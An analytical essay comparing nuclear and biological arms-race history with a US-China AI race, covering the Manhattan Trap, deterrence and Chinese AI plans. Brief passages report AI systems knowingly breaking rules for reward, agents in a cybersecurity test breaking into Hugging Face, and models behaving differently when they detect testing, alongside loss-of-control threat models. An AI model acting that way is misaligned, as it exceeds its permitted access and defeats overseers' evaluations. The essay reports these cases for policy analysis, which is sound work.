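The Soviet Union first tested a design like Mike three years after the US Mike test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). Strauss had put the gap at less than a year by counting Joe-4 as a hydrogen bomb, which made Truman's decision seem to have come barely in time. Joe-4 was still a serious weapon, since an aircraft could drop it and it was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*).

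### What would waiting have cost?

York had worked on the American hydrogen bomb and was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. He imagined that Truman had taken the committee's advice and that the Soviet Union had ignored the American example. In his scenario, the Soviet Union tests Joe-4 in August 1953, as it really did. The United States already has King, a slightly more powerful bomb, so it has lost nothing yet. But the test reveals that the Soviet Union is working on fusion, and the United States starts a crash programme of its own.

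The American programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to Mike. At the same pace, a programme that began after Joe-4 would have produced a similar bomb in the spring of 1956. York thought the United States might have succeeded by September 1955, because it would by then have had faster computers and results from its boosted bombs. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests its own hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it did in reality, so the two countries finish within months of each other.

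York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because Mike had shown its scientists that a much better design existed. According to a history in Physics Today, Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet programme, ordered every effort on the Soviet bomb within weeks of Mike. But the government had already ordered a test of that bomb for March 1953, so Mike can only have added urgency to an existing programme.

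Mike may also have revealed part of its design. In a 1990 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that Mike's fallout could have shown Soviet scientists that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed, which was the essential secret. They found that British scientists had learned the key to the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled their own analysis of Mike's fallout.

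The weakest part of York's argument is the assumption that the United States could have caught up so quickly. Wellerstein (2012) points out in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the successful design in March 1951 while working on the crash programme, and might not have found it otherwise. If the United States had started only after the Soviet test of November 1955 and again needed 33 months, it would have had the hydrogen bomb in August 1958, almost three years after the Soviet Union. But Wellerstein puts the stockpiles in 1955 at 3,057 American atomic weapons and 200 Soviet ones, and the United States also had far better means of delivering them. He doubts that even a Soviet monopoly on hydrogen bombs would have made the American deterrent fail.

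Bundy found York's case "persuasive technically, but not politically". A president who had held back and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have been badly damaged politically. That damage would not in itself have made the country less safe, but a frightened public might have demanded something more reckless than the original programme. Washington's response to the imaginary missile gap a few years later suggests that Bundy was right to worry.

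### Would Stalin have held back too?

Andrei Sakharov, who invented the design of the Soviet Joe-4 bomb and contributed to its successor, thought American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. He later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, so he had no wish to flatter the Soviet government. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen any American decision to abandon or suspend the hydrogen bomb as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on in either case, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake.

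Sakharov was a physicist in his twenties when Truman made his decision, and he was not present when Stalin made his. He also had his own work to justify. His friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev, reviewing his memoirs in *Sakharov in His Own Words*, found patriotic justification but no repentance, and more sympathy for Teller, the Super's leading advocate, than for Oppenheimer. But other evidence supports him. Stalin suspected that American proposals for international control of atomic energy were a way to make the American monopoly permanent, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Holloway also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated American restraint.

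A rival can't return restraint that it doesn't see, and a country that keeps all its nuclear work secret makes its restraint very hard to see. In 1948 the United States had scientists studying a hydrogen bomb known as the Super, but the work had a low priority and had produced no practical result. The spy Klaus Fuchs passed on what he knew of it, and his information was so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. They responded by setting up a second team of theorists, which included Sakharov, even though the United States was in effect already holding back.

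York and Sakharov could both be right. York's two scenarios assume that the Soviet Union ignores American restraint, and he concludes that the United States would have been safe anyway. They differ over York's hope that a delay might have allowed Eisenhower and Khrushchev to stop the weapon by agreement. York put the chance of this at much less than even, but thought the prize was worth a small risk. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test, so a modest delay would have put the question to different leaders. The new leaders might not have been much more receptive, though. When Sakharov later pleaded with Khrushchev to call off a nuclear test, Khrushchev told him that policy had to come "from a position of strength".

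### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked for nothing in return. By 1973 the United States had destroyed the anthrax and several other agents it had ready for use.

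Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a history of the decision, explains why officials thought they were giving up so little. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather, and may spread back to the side that used them, so generals had few plans for using them. If an enemy attacked with germs, the United States could answer with nuclear weapons, or as Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "we'll nuke 'em." Germ weapons were also far cheaper than nuclear ones, so American research might have shown poorer countries how to threaten a superpower. The United States had more to lose than to gain if such weapons became common.

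The United States judged that other weapons could take the place of biological ones, even though biological weapons seemed militarily useful. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread agents over very large areas. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of an offensive programme, partly in case the Soviet Union had one.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no system of inspections. From the early 1970s, much of the Soviet work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to make civilian medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on plague, smallpox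 and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on bad meat.

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield calls the Soviet biological weapons programme the largest in history and another mistaken race. Soviet officials believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, so they cheated too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed in a secret American programme until he toured the former American sites in December 1991 and found none. Nixon had publicly renounced the weapons and had them destroyed, yet a well-informed Soviet scientist still thought it was a trick more than twenty years later. Sakharov had expected much the same reaction from Stalin, who died long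 before Nixon's decision.

The United States may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. But fear of the United States only partly explains the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, decades before the United States renounced them. Its leading biologists also saw military money as a way to rebuild a field that Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had ruined. People with those motives might have carried on even if they had believed Nixon.

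### Why the United States still lost little

Nixon's decision did not stop the Soviet programme, but it was still reasonable, because American biological weapons would have added almost nothing to a nuclear deterrent that already covered the same threat. Keeping them would also have meant more dangerous laboratories, more people who knew how to make the weapons, and a real American programme for Soviet officials to point to.

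The United States had much less warning of a biological programme than it would have had of a hydrogen bomb. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, and the weapon can be tested without an explosion. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet effort only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Because warning was so limited, Nixon's policy relied heavily on retaliation, but a nuclear threat may not deter an attacker who expects the outbreak to look natural. Defensive research reduced this danger but could not remove it.

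The case for holding back depends heavily on how much would be lost by falling behind. Let *q* be the chance that a rival holds back in return, *B* the benefit if it does, and *L* the loss from falling behind if it does not. Holding back is the better choice when *q* × *B* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *L*. To use invented numbers, if *B* is 10 and *L* is 1, *q* has to be above about 9 per cent. If *L* is 100, *q* has to be above about 91 per cent. Someone who agrees with Sakharov that *q* was close to zero can still support restraint if *L* was also close to zero, especially if building would have helped the rival or caused accidents at home.

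In 1940 *L* was enormous, because Britain had no comparable weapon with which to deter a German bomb. Japan had no such weapon in August 1945 either, so a lead of even a few months would have been decisive for the United States. By 1949 the United States could answer an attack with its atomic bombs, so a Soviet lead of several months in hydrogen bombs would have decided very little.

Restraint is also less risky when a country keeps the ability to catch up. Oppenheimer's committee wanted to continue work on boosted fission bombs and basic research on fusion, and Nixon kept the defensive biology laboratories. Both policies would have shortened the time the United States needed to respond to a Soviet breakthrough. But a rival may not be able to tell such precautions from a hidden weapons programme, particularly in biology, where defensive and offensive research involve much of the same work.

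## How well does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

When the US-China commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, it treated AI like the atomic bomb in 1940, when falling behind might have been fatal, rather than the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But AI differs from the bomb in several ways, most of which make racing harder to defend.

### Six differences

**An advanced AI system would act on its own, whereas an atomic bomb does nothing until someone sets it off.** A bomb's owners can lose it or use it by mistake, but it pursues no aims. Much of an advanced AI's military value would come from its ability to act on its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that developers reward an AI for its behavior without knowing the reasons behind it. Some systems already break rules knowingly to get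 the reward. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This difference between AI and nuclear weapons weakens the case for racing, because a state gains little by being first to build a weapon it cannot direct.

**A country that came second with the bomb could still deter the first.** The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after the United States and soon had enough of them to make attacking it very dangerous. If the first superintelligence could disarm every other country, coming second would be worthless, and the case for racing would be stronger than it was for the bomb. But the leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons, which nobody had in 1940. If those weapons still deter attacks, the country that comes second in AI is much safer than Britain would have been if Germany had built the bomb first.

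**AI has far more civilian uses than the hydrogen bomb.** It can help find drugs and write software, so declining to build it means giving up benefits that the bomb did not offer. That supports developing AI but is a weak reason to race, since patients can benefit from drugs found with another country's model. Civilian uses also mean that a rival's data centres are poor evidence that it is preparing for domination.

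**Companies build most frontier AI**, whereas the US government owned the Manhattan Project and could have stopped it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers with opposing views, the political scientist Sarah Kreps warns that a mistake by a company could set off an international crisis that no government intended. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes in the same collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if others do. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers were getting days or weeks to examine them. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. A government that joins the race adds to the competitive pressure, and if its side wins, it still has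 to control the company that owns the AI.

**AI progress is harder to measure than a missile arsenal.** Satellites settled the dispute over the missile gap by photographing launchers. They can photograph data centres too, but not the models inside, and the tests that developers use to compare models are imprecise. This makes racing more tempting and gives some support to the insurance argument that Frisch and Peierls made in 1940, because a warning of a rival's progress might come too late. But it is also harder to show that the rival is real, so racing is more likely to be a mistake.

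**AI is easier to steal.** Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet physicists details of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief with enough chips can run it immediately. According to Brundage, security experts at RAND found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. Theft could quickly erase an expensive lead, which makes the lead less worth paying for. Stricter security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman note that it may put off talented researchers, and that gathering the work in one place makes it an easier target.

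### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project faced one danger that resembles loss of control, because the bomb might have done far more than its owners intended and left nobody to correct the mistake. Edward Teller calculated in 1942 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He raised this with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

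Fusion could spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and very hot nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. But very hot air also loses energy, mainly because its electrons emit radiation, and air is transparent to that radiation, so it escapes easily.

Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger by treating every collision as a reaction. They still found that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were roughly 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have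 required fissioning well over a thousand tonnes of material at once, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned about a kilogram.

The report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. At the first test, in July 1945, James Conant saw the flash and thought for a moment that the air had caught fire. But the scientists had studied the danger beforehand, and did not risk the planet on a guess, as people often say they did. An OpenAI researcher repeated the popular version in 2026, when signing an open letter about slowing AI. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* replied that calculations at Los Alamos had ruled out Teller's theory before the test.

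Arthur Compton, who had feared a German bomb in 1942, later said it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He remembered that he would have stopped if the risk had been above about three in a million. The source of this number is unclear, since the calculation compared energies and gave no odds. But Compton believed in the race as firmly as anyone and still thought some level of risk was too high to accept. The 15 per cent chance of catastrophe in the model by Roussel and colleagues is 50,000 times his limit.

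### Why there is no such calculation for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called for AI companies to do a similar calculation before they build highly advanced AI. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he and three students put the chance of such an AI becoming a threat at 90 per cent. This number has much weaker foundations than the earlier result. The physicists knew the forces between nuclei very well, and still got a safe answer when they assumed the worst about what they did not know. If we assume the worst about a superintelligence, that it wants power and can take it, the answer is disaster. So researchers have to argue about how likely the worst case is, without an established theory for working it out.

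Testing AI models helps less than one might hope. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. That finding applied only to GPT-4, so OpenAI had to test its next model separately. Unlike nitrogen, which behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and Rendall and colleagues note that they sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

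Even good physicists can get a calculation badly wrong. In 1954, the designers of the Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The report on atmospheric ignition was safer because the physicists who wrote it exaggerated whatever they were unsure of. People rushing to finish an AI are under pressure to treat an unknown as harmless, as Bravo's designers did.

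### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that make superintelligence seem worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. They start from the two assumptions behind their trust game, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, or other states could keep up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or those states could still protect themselves.

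The first danger is **preventive war**. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before its rival's AI is ready. It might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. Amodei gave China and Russia grounds for alarm in 2024, when he wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without much risk of war:

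- China might not realise what superintelligence can do. But then China is not racing to build it, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project this large uses so much electricity and equipment that China would probably notice.
- China might hold off because it expects to win. But then the race is very close, and neither side has time to spare for safety.

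Spying does not solve the problem, because China keeps pace if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

The second danger is **loss of control**. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own builder if it stopped obeying. A sudden leap in ability would leave very little time to adapt control methods that worked on weaker systems, and a race would shorten that time further.

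Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might accept the risk anyway. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. If it thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, it builds, because 10 is less than 20. But suppose that losing control would be *E* times as bad as a Chinese victory, and that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The expected harm is then:

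- Building: 0.1*E*
- Not building: 0.2 × (0.1*E* + 0.9) = 0.02*E* + 0.18

Not building is better if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as foreign domination (*E* > 2.25). Few people would say it is only twice as bad, though a government that thinks mostly about its own survival might come close.

The third danger is **concentrated power at home**. Truman's monopoly of the atomic bomb gave him no power over Congress, because a bomb is useless for arresting opponents or running a government department. Superintelligence could do the work of soldiers and officials, so the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out how to do this takes open political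 debate, which a secret crash programme would mostly prevent.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a decisive advantage and thinks the other side can still be persuaded to hold back. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case, it is weaker against someone who is certain the rival will race regardless.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races might lose the race, start a war, or lose control of AI altogether. A country may provoke a race it could have avoided and then lose it. This risk is easy to overlook because advocates of racing tend to compare an American victory with a Chinese one, as if racing guaranteed an American victory.

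Their account of how war might start does not depend on superintelligence being as powerful as people fear. A race could push armed forces to automate more of their decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for launching missiles, and a country that felt it was falling behind might want something similar. Secret cyberattacks could also disable a country's defences without its knowledge, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

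Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme, although some strategists want to threaten sabotage as a deterrent. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might be just as frightening.

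More encouragingly, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. No country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so Rendall and colleagues think each has a reason to share methods of preventing this. The parallel is imperfect because a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

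### Can a crash programme solve alignment?

Some people would answer these worries with a Manhattan Project for alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung criticise this idea in "Against the Manhattan Project framing of AI alignment" (*Mind & Language*, 2026). The wartime project had a clear goal and mostly scientific and engineering obstacles, and everyone at the first test could see that it had succeeded. People who talk about "solving" alignment often assume that it too is a mainly technical problem that is either solved or not, with a clear measure of success. Friederich and Dung think these assumptions are mistaken and could encourage people to develop AI faster than is responsible.

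An AI might follow instructions well in ordinary work but fail in an emergency, and people disagree about whose intentions it should serve. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a society of people and AI systems could come to harm through their interactions even if no single system were misaligned. Even if alignment is possible, developers must decide for themselves when it is good enough if it comes in degrees and has no agreed test, and a developer that fears a rival will be tempted to decide early.

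### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The Manhattan Trap and the strongest case for racing both assume that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker would need to either destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons before it could fire them or build a nearly perfect defence against them. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. A large lead in AI would not change that unless it also removed the weapons.

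Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons at once is very hard, because they are on submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers, and nobody can rehearse the attack. If an AI gave the attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, and those chances were independent, the chance of destroying every one would be only about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The defender could lower it further with decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker, since the defender could smuggle bombs across the border as criminals smuggle drugs.

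Those chances might not be independent, because a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable many weapons at once. Fearon thinks that isolating these systems from outside networks would do much to prevent this, and that such an attack would probably be temporary. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but nuclear weapons would then hardly be the main worry. Like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks that if AI had such powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with it.

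*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world. The loser could still protect its own territory, though it might lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad. If deterrence is in danger, nuclear states will take desperate steps to preserve it, such as letting more officers launch weapons or automating launches, and accidents will become more likely whoever is ahead. That is true, but an American who expects deterrence to fail can still reasonably prefer that the United States develop AGI first, because the two possible winners are not equally bad. Both the case for racing and the rival's reason to attack are strongest in this situation.

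Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, though a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. The objection is fair with respect to deterrence. But Fearon's argument is about what one state could do to another, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own account. If he is right, states would gain less by winning an AI race, but the danger of losing control of AI would be no smaller.

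### Would it be safer to get there sooner?

Kreps defends speed on different grounds in the same collection, arguing that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, provided that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of computing projects. AGI might then help leaders predict how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid wars that neither side wanted.

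The missile gap supports Kreps on the danger of uncertainty, but satellites ended that uncertainty, not faster missile building. The argument therefore depends mostly on openness, which racing tends to destroy. Kreps recognises that a country that reveals its progress may suffer if its rival stays secret, and suggests that the two proceed in small steps that each can check, which would require them to cooperate. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, so the period may be short even if nobody hurries.

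### What if AI is more like electricity?

AI may resemble electricity more than nuclear weapons. Electricity spread gradually, and the benefits went to countries that rebuilt their factories around it, wherever the inventions came from. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI develops this way, a state could stay competitive without leading, and other states could probably keep up militarily. Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, trained troops and thousands of decisions by people who disagree, so the military advantage may go to whoever is best organised.

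This is a good reply to the Manhattan Trap, because a gradual change gives rivals less reason to attack and developers more time to correct mistakes. But it damages the argument for racing just as much. If coming second is tolerable, a rival's one-year lead is a commercial problem and cannot justify a serious risk of catastrophe. Anyone who wants a crash programme has to argue that AI is like the bomb, and then has to answer the Manhattan Trap's argument.

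An advocate of racing could reply that being late to a general technology can still be ruinous. Countries that industrialised generations after Britain often had little defence against those that industrialised earlier. That is a good reason to train engineers and use AI across the economy. But those countries were decades behind, while a rival's lead in frontier AI is more likely to be months.

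## Are the United States and China racing to superintelligence?

People who say the United States and China are in an AI race may mean that the countries compete in AI, that both are trying to build superintelligence, or that at least one of them would accept less safety to get superintelligence first. The first claim is hard to deny, but it is not enough to support the arms-race argument, since a Chinese lead in factory robots would not justify a crash programme to build something that might escape human control. People often use evidence of competition as if it proved the two stronger claims.

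### The competition and the computing gap

The Chinese and US governments both want to lead in AI. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the plan's opening line, that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance in AI".

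The United States and China start from very different positions. China has plenty of cheap energy but not enough advanced chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of the AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese chipmakers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

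Figures like these understate what Chinese companies can use, because those companies also rent American chips abroad. Huawei's chips are also useful, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has adapted models to run on them. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one at the frontier. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek's latest model as of May was trained on American chips that the United States bans from sale to China.

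Despite this shortage, Chinese models are fairly close to American ones. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026, and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain.

### What does Washington want to win?

President Trump talks about AI as a contest that somebody will win outright. On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces". He also described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

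Trump did not explain what winning meant, and his officials have often meant something other than superintelligence. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The AI Action Plan fits this aim. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, wide adoption of American technology, and more government use of AI, especially by the military. These measures would also help a company trying to build superintelligence, but a government could want all of them without believing in superintelligence.

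The Trump administration's policy on chip exports is hard to reconcile with a race to a decisive advantage. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, partly because officials feared that China might reach AGI first. In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, and began reviewing applications case by case. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties. Tencent could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Defense Department had identified both as having ties to the Chinese military. Not all of these approvals led to sales, and Nvidia said in November that it had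 stopped shipping H200s to China.

On 16 November the US government tightened the rules for data centres outside China. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless an American company owns the data centre. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face possible restrictions. The same rule formally ended a Biden-era limit on chip exports that the Commerce Department had declined to enforce since early 2025. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

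Officials disagreed about China policy. Trump said that one wanted to be friendly with China and another wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable. Four days after the new rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on the older chips were necessary.

Sacks supported chip sales because he thought it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. That makes sense if the goal is market share, but much less sense for a government that expects a lead of a few months to decide who dominates the world. In 1943, the United States would not have sold Germany uranium separation equipment in order to keep German physicists dependent on American suppliers.

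Rendall and colleagues treat the H200 decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They also note that in early 2025 the government set out to dismiss its probationary employees, who included most of the federal staff working on AI. A government trying to race could still adopt such policies through incompetence, but neither policy suggests a single-minded effort to reach superintelligence first.

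### What is China trying to build?

China's published plans are mostly about using AI across the economy. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The initiative emphasises economic growth and the problems of an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is a cautious promise with no deadline.

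The Chinese government's use of computing power seems more informative than its words. A state that wanted to build AGI quickly with scarce chips would probably take them from other users and concentrate them in one programme. Transformer found no concerted move to do so. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke also saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They added that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought present methods were probably inadequate for it.

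Some Chinese companies are much more ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, presented a plan for reaching superintelligence, with AGI as only a step along the way. Alibaba had already promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Much of that money will pay for ordinary cloud services, however, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Alibaba's plans are good evidence that the company wants to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state does, just as OpenAI's ambitions don't show what the White House wants.

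CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that China's focus on practical uses of AI does not mean it has lost interest in AGI. Its researchers say that the state is pursuing both, and is backing several routes to AGI instead of relying on large language models alone. These include AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most promising route. On this view, a robot factory may be part of AGI research as well as a practical use of AI.

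CSET's evidence does not really contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, because a government can fund research into AGI for decades without trying to get it before anyone else. American officials could mistake a Chinese institute that studies brain-inspired AI for part of a crash programme, as Soviet leaders did with early American work on the hydrogen bomb.

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House said that they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement brings the idea of superintelligence to the highest level of both governments, but renaming AI does not show that either leader plans to build systems far beyond human ability. The account also comes from the American side.

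The public evidence supports the claim that some companies in both countries seek superintelligence, but it does not establish that the Chinese state is racing for it. A secret state programme is possible, but it would need a very large number of chips, and Chinese developers already complain that they do not have enough.

### Who says there is a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

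The Transformer article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, gives examples of how people have used the story of a US-China race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would help their Chinese competitors. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

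This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but people who profit from a claim can still be right. The American Air Force stood to gain from the belief in a missile gap, but it took satellite photographs to disprove the gap. China might say little in public about superintelligence because it isn't pursuing it, or because it doesn't want to alarm Washington. The lack of a visible programme is therefore better evidence that China isn't pursuing superintelligence than how little it says in public.

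Anthropic's *2028*, one of the more careful cases for staying ahead, argues that democracies must lead because whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Dictators have always depended on people to watch and arrest other people, and capable AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to China's use of facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang, and argues that frontier AI would make such repression cheaper and more pervasive. A Chinese lead would also help China's armed forces, because a government could start using some new abilities, such as finding software flaws, within weeks.

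Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants the government to restrict. But the argument does not depend on Ó hÉigeartaigh being wrong, because near-frontier AI could make repression worse even if Xi Jinping has never wanted superintelligence. Anthropic and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree more about policy than about China's plans. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is much more room for cooperation than Americans usually suppose, whereas Anthropic thinks talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead.

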